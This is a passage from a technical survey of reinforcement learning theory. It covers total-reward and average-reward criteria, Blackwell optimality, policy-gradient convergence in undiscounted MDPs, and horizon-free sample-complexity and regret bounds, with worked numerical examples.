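Even so, two things can go wrong, and Lee and Ryu show both in a small MDP with two separate choices. The first choice is the one just described, between staying for 0 and leaving for 1. A method such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, may learn every value correctly here and still end up with a bad policy. The second choice is between staying for 0 and leaving for −1. The best policy is never to leave, and its value is 0. But if the agent leaves with any positive probability p per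 step, it eventually leaves, so its value is −1 even for p = 0.001 and jumps to 0 only when p is exactly 0. This is a problem for methods that improve a policy through small changes, because they need the value to change smoothly. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value at p = 0.001 is about −0.09, and it rises smoothly to 0 as p shrinks.

Lee and Ryu consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. Language models and most other neural networks that choose actions already do this, because their last stage, softmax, never outputs a probability of exactly zero. All these policies allow the same moves between states, so the states divide in the same way under each policy into recurrent ones, to which the agent is certain to return, and transient ones, which it eventually leaves for good.

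The agent visits a recurrent state infinitely often, so its expected reward there must be 0, or else the total would be infinite. All reward comes from transient states. Let T be the table of probabilities of moving from one transient state to another, and let r list the expected reward in each state. The values of all states are then

V = r + Tr + T²r + … = (I − T)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The powers of T shrink to zero because the agent eventually leaves the transient states, so T does the work that γ does in a discounted sum. Within this set of policies, small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in V.

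The standard formula for the policy gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it, with later visits discounted. At γ = 1 that quantity is undefined. Lee and Ryu replace it with δ(s), the expected number of visits to each transient state s, and prove that the gradient is

∇V = Σ_s δ(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking a in s and following π from then on.

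This gradient is zero in the state where leaving earns 1. An agent that leaves with probability p per step stays for 1/p steps on average but always earns 1, so no change in p would raise its value. The method therefore avoids staying forever, but an agent with p = 0.001 takes a thousand steps on average and has no incentive to leave sooner. The gradient is also zero in the state where leaving earns −1, so the agent is stuck with a value of −1.

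If no reward is negative, losses of the second kind cannot occur. Lee and Ryu prove that policies close to an optimal one then have values close to the optimum, so excluding policies that give some actions zero probability does not lower the value that can be approached in the limit. This result covers the finite MDPs that meet Legg and Hutter's bound. If some rewards are negative, the algorithms converge only to the best value that can be approached by policies that give every action positive probability.

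Lee and Ryu analyse two algorithms. Projected policy gradient adjusts the action probabilities directly and keeps each at or above a minimum α. Natural policy gradient multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s,a)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so they add to 1. The table gives the guarantees when rewards are never negative and every state has a positive starting probability.

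| Algorithm | Where it converges | Bound on the error after k updates |
|---|---|---|
| Projected, minimum probability α | Best policy with all probabilities at least α | Proportional to 1/k |
| Natural, constant step size | Optimal value | Proportional to 1/(k+1) |
| Natural, growing step size | Optimal value | Shrinks by a constant factor per update |

For the projected method, the bound grows with the number of states and actions and with C²(C+1), where C is the longest expected time any permitted policy spends in transient states. C plays the role of the quasi-horizon 1/(1−γ). In Lee and Ryu's small MDP, C equals 1/α because the slowest permitted policy leaves with probability α. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 brings the result closer to the optimum but raises C²(C+1) from 1,100 to about a million.

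The natural method's bounds do not depend directly on the number of states or actions. With growing steps, each update multiplies the bound by 1 − 1/ϑ, where ϑ is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's expected visits to a state and the probability of starting there. Suppose there are ten states, each equally likely to be the start. If the optimal policy visits its most-visited state once on average, ϑ is 10 and the bound falls to a hundredth of its initial value after 44 updates. If it visits that state five times on average, ϑ is 50 and the same reduction takes 228 updates. The user has to know ϑ to choose the step sizes, which must grow by a factor of at least ϑ/(ϑ−1) per update.

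These guarantees assume exact knowledge of Q. Lee and Ryu also consider an agent that estimates Q from a simulator. The number of samples it needs to estimate Q to within ε is proportional to h³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where h is the number of steps after which the agent has left the transient states with probability at least one half, whatever its starting state. h corresponds to the effective horizon, but it depends on the environment and the policy rather than on a designer's choice of γ.

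Lee and Ryu tested the algorithms with exact gradients on two small grid worlds, where the only reward was 1 for reaching a goal. Both versions of the natural method reached the optimal value, and the version with growing steps was faster. The projected method stopped short of the optimal value, but it got closer when α was smaller. On the MDP with the two separate choices, every algorithm kept a positive error, as the theory predicts.

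These results do not yet cover the training of language models. The proofs require a separate set of probabilities for every state, and Lee and Ryu leave neural networks, which share parameters between states, to future work. A language model's state is all the text so far, so the number of states is finite only if the text has a maximum length. Without a maximum, the waiting example is possible again, because a model that earned 1 − 1/t for finishing its answer after t words could always do better by writing one more word.

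## Is average reward a better undiscounted measure?

Bounding total reward removes the discount factor but leaves some environments without a best policy. Average reward also needs no discount factor, and it doesn't limit the total reward an agent can collect. For a policy that earns rewards r_1, r_2, …, the average reward is the limit of E[r_1 + … + r_m]/m as m grows.

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, this limit exists for every policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, but it may not exist for other policies. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and an agent alternates between them in runs of doubling length: one step at 1, two at 0, four at 1, eight at 0 and so on. Its average reward is 5/7 after 7 steps, 1/3 after 15, 21/31 after 31 and 1/3 again after 63. The average keeps moving between 1/3 and about 2/3, so it has no limit.

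*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines average reward as the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, which is 1/3 here. In a finite MDP, this choice doesn't affect the best achievable score, because some optimal policy has a running average that converges.

### Hutter's equality theorem

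Hutter compares the average reward with V_k, the normalised discounted value of the rewards from step k onward. If V_k converges as k grows, and the running average also converges, their limits are equal. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards, whether or not it comes from an MDP, and for any discount weights that have a finite sum and never increase.

One limit can exist without the other, depending on how the quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k grows:

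- If it grows at least in proportion to k, a limit for the average guarantees one for the discounted value.
- If it grows at most in proportion to k, a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average.

Quadratic weights have a quasi-horizon of k + 1 and meet both conditions, so if either limit exists, the other does too. Geometric weights meet only the second condition, and near-harmonic weights meet only the first.

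The first guarantee can fail, as it does for the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whose average is 1/2. With geometric weights, the value just before a 1 is (1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1+γ), and just before a 0 it is γ/(1+γ). With γ = 0.95, the value alternates between 0.513 and 0.487 forever. If the runs of ones and zeros grow longer, the swings become extreme, because a fixed horizon eventually fits inside a single run.

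| Rewards | Average | Geometric value, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic value | Near-harmonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 0.487 and 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings almost from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings almost from 0 to 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the last row, each run starts at a step k that is a power of 2 and ends just before step 2k. Quadratic weights give that run half of the remaining weight, the next run a quarter, and so on. The value is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 at the start of a run of ones, and 1/3 at the start of a run of zeros. Near-harmonic weights extend far enough ahead to cover more and more runs as k grows, so the value converges to 1/2.

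The weights must not increase, because otherwise they could count only particular steps. For example, weights that are zero on every odd step give the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … a value of 0.

Despite the theorem, an agent that maximizes discounted reward can choose differently from one that maximizes average reward. The theorem compares the two measures on the same rewards late in an agent's life, but an agent chooses between different reward sequences from the start. In the earlier choice between three actions, the agent with γ = 0.9 preferred a steady 10 after five steps to a steady 11 after six. Each sequence's long-run discounted value equals its average, as the theorem requires, but the agent still chose the sequence with the lower average.

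### When every policy averages zero

In a reward-summable environment, an agent's running average after m steps is at most 1/m. Every policy therefore has an average reward of 0, whether its total reward is 1 or 0. Average reward cannot replace total reward in Legg and Hutter's measure, because every agent would get the same score in every environment they allow.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same problem in tasks that end, such as games, when the model represents the end as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. They suggest sending the agent from the final state back to the start, provided every policy is certain to finish. The average reward is then the expected reward per episode divided by the expected episode length.

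But repeating the task can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can get a reward of 0.6 in five steps or 1 in twenty, and returning to the start takes one more step with no reward. In a single episode, the longer task gives more total reward. With repetition, the shorter task averages 0.6/6 = 0.1 per step and the longer one 1/21, or about 0.048. The shorter task is now better because each step spent on one episode delays the next. Repetition also breaks Legg and Hutter's bound, since the rewards of successive episodes add up without limit.

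### The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Average reward is better suited to tasks that never end, such as routing internet packets or managing a warehouse's stock. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is ill-founded for such tasks if the agent uses function approximation. Such an agent computes its actions from a limited set of parameters, such as those of a neural network, so it cannot represent every possible policy.

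Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. A finite MDP always has such a policy, but the agent may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the agent can represent, one may have a higher value in some states and another in others, and the definition doesn't determine which is better.

For example, suppose a sorting machine receives heavy and light parcels at random, in equal numbers, but its program treats them all alike. Setting 1 earns 1 for a heavy parcel and nothing for a light one. Setting 2 earns nothing for a heavy parcel and 0.9 for a light one. With γ = 0.9, the unnormalised discounted values are:

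| Policy | Value if the next parcel is heavy | Value if the next parcel is light | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always setting 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Always setting 2 | 4.05 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Neither policy has the higher value in both states. Mixing the settings at random doesn't produce a policy that is best in both, because using setting 1 more often always raises the first value and lowers the second. Average reward gives each policy one number, which is higher for setting 1.

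A natural way to combine the discounted values is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. Let d(s) be the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in state s, v(s) the unnormalised discounted value of s, and r̄ the average reward. Then

Σ_s d(s) · v(s) = r̄/(1−γ)

This is because, if the agent's first state is drawn with probabilities d(s), its state at every later step has the same probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore r̄ at every step, and the expected discounted sum is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1−γ). In the example, setting 1 has a mean value of (5.5 + 4.5)/2 = 5, which is 0.5/0.1, and setting 2 has a mean value of 4.5, which is 0.45/0.1. Because 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, ranking policies by mean value gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever the value of γ.

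Ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both choices lead back to the start after five steps, they average 0.2 and 0.4 per step. An algorithm such as Q-learning compares the two actions' discounted values at the point of choice, so it ranks the larger reward higher only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above 0.84. The identity instead averages discounted values over all the states that each policy visits, including those just before the larger reward.

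### Fixing where the agent starts

One reply is to fix the probability of starting in each state and maximise the expected discounted value of the starting state. Every policy then has a single score, so a best representable policy is well defined, at least when there are finitely many policies. Dewanto and Gallagher note that discounted policy gradient methods already use this objective. The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong, although they consider this reply and object that it gives too much weight to the start of an agent's life.

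In the parcel example, setting 1 scores higher if the first parcel has more than about a 24% chance of being heavy. If the first parcel is always light, setting 2 scores higher, 4.95 to 4.5. The machine then earns 0.05 less per parcel on average, forever, because the first parcel changed which setting scored higher.

*Black-box Off-policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that this objective, the normalised discounted value from a fixed start, equals the average reward in a modified process that jumps back to the start with probability 1−γ after every step. If every restart brings a light parcel and γ = 0.9, 55% of parcels are light, made up of the 10% that follow a restart and half of the remaining 90%. The average reward is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 under setting 2 and 0.45 under setting 1. These are the discounted values divided by 10.

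The agent may also need real restarts to learn. The method in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) must be able to return to the start at any time. Without restarts, an agent that leaves the states near the start for good gets too little experience of them to learn from. The agent in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise learns in episodes of random length, averaging 1/(1−γ) steps. A warehouse in operation can't restart this often, though a simulated robot can.

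Average reward has a similar weakness if the long-run average depends on where the agent starts. Suppose the sorting program may run in a plant that receives only heavy parcels or in one that receives only light ones. Setting 1 has the higher average with heavy parcels and setting 2 with light ones, so the averages don't give a single ranking of the policies either. Naik and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the starting state has no long-run effect. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which adopts average reward because of their argument, makes the same assumption for every policy. The case for average reward is therefore strongest where an agent can recover from its early circumstances.

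### Blackwell optimality

Another way to avoid choosing γ is to look for a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. The proof uses the fact that a policy's discounted value in a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies can therefore cross only finitely often as γ rises, unless they are always equal. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so their ranking stops changing after the last crossing.

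A Blackwell-optimal policy maximises average reward, but the converse is false, because rewards earned in any finite period don't affect the average. In a finite reward-summable MDP, where all averages are zero, a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises total reward, since discounted sums approach the total as γ approaches 1. Ties in total reward are broken in favour of earlier rewards, so the agent described above, which can stay for 0 or leave for 1, leaves at once. With infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist. For example, in the environment where acting at step t earns 1 − 1/t, the best step to act keeps getting later as γ rises.

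Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, distinguish two thresholds for γ that earlier work had often confused. In their example, an agent chooses once between three sequences of rewards, some of them negative:

| Action | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, then 0 forever | 1 |
| Second | 0, 6, −8, then 0 forever | 6γ − 8γ² |
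| Third | 0, 8/3, −16/9, then 0 forever | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

The first action is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upward, so it is Blackwell optimal. But at γ = 3/4 the third action also has a value of 1, so an algorithm using this γ may return it. Every discounted-optimal policy is certain to be Blackwell optimal only when γ is above 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this second threshold the Blackwell discount factor.

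They also derive an upper bound on it, so an algorithm can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem. The bound is extremely conservative. For an MDP with two states, probabilities that are multiples of 0.1 and rewards that are multiples of 0.1 up to 1, it puts γ within about 4 × 10⁻²³ of 1, so close that double-precision arithmetic would round γ to exactly 1.

In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tighten such bounds, but some problems still need a γ very close to 1. They cite examples with random transitions in which 1/(1−γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. This is about a million for 60 states. A lower γ can be enough to maximise average reward alone. For deterministic problems with whole-number rewards of size at most W, they cite a bound of 8Wn³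 on the 1/(1−γ) needed.

Typical problems may need a much lower γ. In one small grid world, Dewanto and Gallagher found a threshold of about 0.83. But the agent can't compute the threshold in advance, because it depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent is still learning. The general bounds don't help, because they require the common denominator of those probabilities. Setting γ very close to 1 to be safe slows learning and, as Naik and colleagues note, makes most algorithms that learn discounted values increasingly unstable.

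### Learning to maximise average reward

Algorithms can also work with the average directly. Because the average is often the same from every state, they need another way to compare states. They usually use a state's bias, which is how much more or less reward the agent collects starting there than if it earned its long-run average at every step. The earlier robot earns 1 per step in room B and needs one step without reward to get there from room A. Its best average is 1 from either room, but it misses one reward by starting in A, so A's bias is 1 lower than B's.

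Differential Q-learning, which Kazemi and colleagues use, learns the average r̄ and the relative values of actions together. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and reaches state s′, the algorithm calculates

e = r − r̄ + (the highest Q(s′, a′) over actions a′) − Q(s, a)

It then changes Q(s, a) by a small multiple of the error e, and r̄ by a smaller or larger multiple of e. Subtracting r̄ from each reward keeps the totals from growing without limit, which is one of the purposes of γ in ordinary Q-learning. The estimate r̄ converges to the best average reward if a few technical conditions hold and the MDP is communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other.

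Kazemi and colleagues apply this to omega-regular objectives, which are rules about an agent's behaviour over an endless run, such as "keep returning to the charging station". A small automaton tracks the agent's progress, and the algorithm learns on the combined states of environment and automaton. Earlier methods mostly turned such rules into discounted rewards and restarted the agent periodically. Learning from a single run is harder because the automaton may enter states it cannot leave, even if the agent can move freely in the environment. Kazemi and colleagues construct a reward system that keeps the combined states communicating, meaning that the agent can reach any of them from any other.

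Their construction covers rules that no finite run of early steps can break, which suits average reward because it is unaffected by those steps. A rule such as "never enter the laboratory" doesn't qualify, since one early entry breaks it permanently. They also handle average-reward (or mean-payoff) objectives by maximising the average among the policies that best satisfy the rule. In their experiments without restarts, the method reliably found optimal policies, including where earlier methods failed. When the other methods could use restarts, its training time was still competitive.

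Theorists have meanwhile worked out how much data average-reward learning needs. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, study an agent with a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from these samples and then solves the estimated MDP. To get within ε of the best average, it needs a number of samples proportional to

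S · A · H · log(SA/p) / ε²

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, p is the permitted probability of failure, and H is 1 plus the difference between the highest and lowest bias under optimal behaviour. A comparable bound from 2022 grew with 1/ε³, which is a hundred times as large for ε = 0.01. Zurek and Chen reached 1/ε² in 2024, apart from logarithmic factors. The new result removes the excess factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no method with a sampling plan fixed in advance can improve on it by more than a constant factor across all such problems.

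For discounted reward, the corresponding number of samples is proportional to S·A·log(SA/p)/((1−γ)³ε²), with ε measured on unnormalised values. On normalised values, which are 1−γ times as large, this becomes S·A·log(SA/p)/((1−γ)ε²). The two formulas have the same form, with H in place of the quasi-horizon 1/(1−γ). Looking far ahead therefore still takes more samples under average reward, but the environment determines how many more.

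The method that achieves the bound with H uses discounting, with a γ tuned to the problem. The identity for average reward helps explain why this works. An agent that follows the policy with the best average r̄* has an unnormalised discounted value of at least r̄*/(1−γ) − B in every state, where B = H − 1 is the spread in bias. A discounted-optimal policy does at least as well in every state, and so also on average over the states it visits. The identity then implies that its average reward is at least r̄* − (1−γ)B. In Naik and colleagues' example with two five-step loops, B is 3.2 and the wrong choice loses 0.2 per step, so any γ above 0.9375 is certain to avoid it, although the actual threshold is 0.84. An agent that accepts a small loss can therefore choose γ from a bound on B, without knowing the Blackwell discount factor.

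Zurek and Chen also analyse solving the estimated MDP for average reward without discounting. The number of samples needed then grows with the diameter, which is the longest expected time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another. The diameter is at least B and can be much larger, but the agent doesn't have to know it.

Other recent work extends such guarantees. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers agents that must also meet a long-run constraint. The amount of data they need depends partly on how much room the constraint leaves. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the first such bound for policy gradient methods in weakly communicating MDPs. In these MDPs, the agent can always move between the states in one set, and it soon leaves any other states for good whatever it does. As *Sample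 Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) explains, the best average reward in such an MDP is the same from every state.

Under this assumption, no mistake can permanently lower the best average reward an agent can achieve. Hutter objects that real mistakes can be permanent, since an agent that loses an arm doesn't get it back. An agent that must learn which actions are irreversible may therefore lose the ability to achieve the best average before it has enough data to learn how, and none of these guarantees covers that loss.

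## Does bounding total reward make long tasks as easy to learn as short ones?

Learning theorists also require total reward to be at most one, but for a different reason from Legg and Hutter's. They mostly study agents that learn in episodes, such as games or deliveries, each lasting a fixed number of steps H. An episode's total reward is finite anyway, and they use the bound to put short and long episodes on the same scale.

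### A common scale

If each step can give a reward of up to 1, an episode of H steps can give a total of up to H. A policy that earns 5 less than the best one loses half of the largest possible total in a 10-step episode, but only 0.5% of it in a 1,000-step episode. An error that grows with H may therefore reflect larger totals rather than harder learning. Dividing all rewards by the largest possible total removes this effect.

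Theorists measure learning in two ways. One is regret, the reward a learner loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. When the total reward in each episode is at most 1, regret can't exceed K, so an upper bound on regret is informative only if it is below K. The other is the number of episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Both measure experience in episodes, although a longer episode takes more time and yields more observations.

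The shortest tasks, used here as the baseline, have one-step episodes and are called contextual bandits. In each episode, the agent sees one of S states, picks one of A actions and receives a reward. Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 50% plus ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, and there are S·A combinations to try. A learner therefore needs on the order of SA/ε² episodes, and its regret over K episodes is at least on the order of √(SAK). For 10 states and 4 actions, that is about 6,300 over a million episodes, or 0.006 per episode. Longer episodes can't make the worst case easier, because an MDP may have a bandit as its first step and give no reward afterwards.

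Theorists use two versions of the bound. In a task of H steps, the stricter version allows no single step to give more than 1/H, a condition that Wang, Du and colleagues call reward uniformity in *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* The looser version limits only the total. A robot that earns 1 for delivering a parcel, and nothing before then, meets only the looser bound. An algorithm designed for reward uniformity can handle this robot if it divides every reward by H, but it must then estimate values H times as precisely. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) note in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* that this multiplies the number of episodes in the guarantee by H², which is a million for H = 1,000.

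If the dynamics are the same at every step, the looser version still rules out most large rewards. Li, Wang and Yang (2021) prove in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent can ever take the same action in the same state twice in one episode, the reward for it is at most 2S/H. With luck, the agent could keep repeating the loop that brings it back to that state. Each loop needs at most S steps, so the agent could collect the reward at least H/(2S) times, and the total must stay within 1. With 10 states and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.02. Only something that can happen just once per episode, such as a final delivery, can earn more.

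### From a conjecture to a bound without H

In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether long episodes are harder to learn when rewards are on a common scale. The best existing guarantees depended only superficially on the episode length H, but Jiang and Agarwal suspected that the technical assumptions behind those guarantees hid the difficulty of long episodes. They conjectured that when only the total reward is bounded, some MDPs require on the order of SAH/ε² episodes, which corresponds to a regret of √(SAHK).

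Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, gave a partial answer. Their algorithm, EULER, is optimistic. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of any action it has seldom tried, and so keeps trying the action until the evidence counts against it. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

√(SAK) + S^1.5 · A · H² · (√S + √H)

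The first term matches the bandit rate and doesn't contain H. The second doesn't grow with K, but it is 4.4 billion for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 1,000, so the bound gives no information until the agent has played more episodes than that. (Zhang and colleagues list a second term smaller by a factor of H, apparently because they divide earlier bounds by H, but Zanette and Brunskill's formula already assumes total reward of at most 1.) Jiang and Agarwal had argued that the interesting case in control tasks with long episodes is a learner with far fewer episodes than steps per episode. This bound gives no information in that case.

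In 2020 Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture with an algorithm whose number of episodes grows only with the cube of log H. Because the dynamics never change, a transition recorded at step 3 can also be used to simulate step 900. The algorithm evaluates a very large set of candidate policies by combining recorded transitions, and it plays new episodes only when the records run out too often. Its running time is exponential. Zhang and colleagues soon replaced it with an efficient optimistic algorithm whose regret is √(SAK) + S²A, multiplied by logarithms of S, A, H and K. For S = 10 and A = 4, the part of the regret that does not grow with K falls to 400, ignoring logarithms.

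Li and colleagues then used discounting in their proof to remove H altogether from the number of episodes needed. When the episode length is fixed, policies may depend on the step number, so the number of policies grows exponentially with H. With discounting, they only had to consider the A^S policies that assign one action to each state, about a million for S = 10 and A = 4. With a suitable γ, such a policy's discounted value differs from its undiscounted value over H steps by at most a factor that depends only on S. Trying all of these policies therefore collects enough data about every state and action, however long the episodes are. But both this factor and the number of episodes grow exponentially with S.

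Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, replaced the exponential with a polynomial. They traced one logarithm of H to the way regret proofs count visits. The proofs add 1/n for the nth visit to each state-action pair, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is about ln n. A single episode can contain H visits, which adds a ln H term. They avoided this by collecting enough visits in early episodes and starting the sum after those. If each of K episodes typically brings 1,000 visits, the terms from 1/1,001 to 1/(1,000K) add up to about ln K, and the total is about the same if each episode brings a million visits.

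This left a regret of √(S⁹A³K), far above the bandit rate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, matched the bandit rate in the leading term with a regret of √(SAK) + S⁸A³. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For S = 10, A = 4 and H = 1,000, its last column gives the number of episodes each formula requires to guarantee an average loss of at most 0.1 per episode, or a policy within 0.1 of the best.

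| Result | Bound | Dependence on H | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanette and Brunskill, 2019 | Regret √(SAK) + S^1.5·A·H²(√S + √H) | Polynomial, in the fixed cost | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes | Logarithmic | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Regret √(SAK) + S²A | Logarithmic | 10,500 |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes | None | 10²¹, if the exponent is S |
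| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Regret √(S⁹A³K) | None | 6.4 × 10¹² |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Regret √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | None | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lower bound | Regret √(SAK) | None | 4,000 |

### A coarse grid for the values

To choose an action, an agent needs the expected value of the state it leads to, and that value depends on how many steps remain. A task of H steps therefore has H lists of values, each with one number per state, and the agent must estimate expectations for all of them from the same samples. With more lists, at least one estimate is more likely to be badly wrong. Ensuring accuracy for each list separately multiplies the number of samples needed by log H. The agent can avoid this dependence on H by making its estimates accurate for every possible list, but that introduces a factor of S, the number of states.

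Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by using the order of the lists. If rewards are never negative and the dynamics never change, an agent with more steps left can follow the plan for fewer steps and earn at least as much reward. The best achievable value of each state therefore never rises as an episode goes on. It starts at 1 or less and never drops below 0.

Now round every value down to a multiple of 0.01. Each state's rounded value can drop at most 100 times, so ten states allow at most 1,000 drops between them. At most 1,001 different rounded lists can occur, whether the episode has ten thousand steps or 10¹⁰⁰. (Zhou and colleagues use a spacing of 1/S², which is 0.01 for ten states.)

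Simple rounding is too crude for the best rate, because the size of the optimistic bonus depends on how much the next state's value varies. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and their values are 0.0299 and 0.0301. Rounding these to 0.02 and 0.03 raises the standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.005, fifty times as much. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only the values that lie well away from the average. This allows more lists, up to 400,000 for ten states, but the number still doesn't depend on H. For the values near the average, they use a second new result. The gaps between the next state's value and its expected value, added up over an episode, have an expected sum of at most 2S, however long the episode is.

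The algorithm also plans for slightly less than a full episode, which leaves time to explore if the agent comes across an action it has hardly tried. Planning for fewer steps loses little reward.

### The price of removing H

For S = 10 and A = 4, the constant term S⁸A³ is 6.4 billion. The main term, √(40K), reaches that size only after about 10¹⁸ episodes, which would take 32 million years at a thousand episodes per second. For the first 6.4 billion episodes, the bound gives no information.

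At realistic episode lengths, the 2020 bound gives a much better guarantee. Zhou and colleagues restate it as √(SAK log H) + S²A log H. When H is a million, the new bound drops below it only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. The older bound's fixed term, S²A log H, exceeds the new bound's fixed term only if log H is above S⁶A², which is 16 million here, so H would need about seven million digits. The new result matters because it answers Jiang and Agarwal's question by showing that, after enough episodes, the length of an episode doesn't affect the worst-case rate of learning.

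The large fixed term may come from the proof rather than the problem, since no known lower bound requires it. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether it can be reduced or removed, and suggest that it might instead be possible to prove a lower bound on this term, such as S^(1+α)·A for some positive α. Such a bound would show that MDPs are harder than bandits for a learner with few episodes, even though the two have the same long-run rate.

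The guarantee covers only MDPs with a modest number of states, since both terms grow with S. This excludes most of the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure, where a state may be a complete history. The dynamics must also be the same at every step. If they can change, the agent has S·A·H combinations to learn instead of S·A, and a factor of √H in the regret is unavoidable. Rewards must not be negative, because with penalties an agent might prefer to have fewer steps left, and values could then rise during an episode. Zhou and colleagues also assume the agent knows the reward function, since they regard learning it as a minor difficulty.

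*Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to MDPs with very many or infinitely many states. In a linear MDP, d known numbers describe each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these numbers. The regret bound is d^5.5·√K + d^6.5, up to factors logarithmic in H, and doesn't depend on the number of states. For d = 10, the bound falls below K only after about 10¹¹ episodes.

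No one knows how to run this algorithm efficiently. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) describes an efficient method for linear MDPs whose dynamics may change from step to step, but its regret depends on H. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the main term is d√(H³K) in the worst case. Dividing by H to bound total reward by one still leaves d√(HK). Finding an efficient horizon-free algorithm for linear MDPs remains an open problem.

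### Discounted MDPs

With discounting, the quasi-horizon 1/(1−γ) replaces H. When values are unnormalised, Zurek and Chen's bound on the number of samples for an agent with a simulator grows as 1/(1−γ)³, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 with ε fixed multiplies the bound by 1,000.

Most of that increase again comes from the scale of the values. When values are normalised, the bound is proportional to SA·log(SA/p)/((1−γ)ε²), where p is the permitted probability of failure, so the same change in γ multiplies the number of samples by only 10.

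The last factor reflects how rarely some important events happen. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently, with a 0.01 probability of breaking down at each step. At γ = 0.99 its normalised value is about 0.50, compared with about 0.48 if the probability were 0.011. To estimate the probability to within 10% of its value, the agent has to see about 100 breakdowns, which takes about 10,000 samples. If breakdowns were ten times as rare and γ were 0.999, it would need ten times as many samples. Zurek and Chen cite a lower bound showing that no smaller power of 1/(1−γ) is enough in the worst case, even for agents that choose each sample based on earlier ones.

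But this formula counts single steps, while the results for episodes count whole episodes. To compare simulators with episodes, Li and colleagues count samples in batches of H. Counting in batches of 1/(1−γ) removes the remaining factor of 1/(1−γ), which leaves SA·log(SA/p)/ε² batches. In the machine example, the 10,000 samples at γ = 0.99 and the 100,000 samples at γ = 0.999 both make 100 batches. By this measure, a longer horizon doesn't make discounted problems harder to learn in the worst case, although each batch takes longer to collect.

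This setting is easier than the one Jiang and Agarwal asked about. With a simulator, the agent can sample from any state without first having to reach it. Normalised discounting also limits the weight on each reward to at most 1−γ, so it resembles reward uniformity more than it resembles a bound on the total alone.

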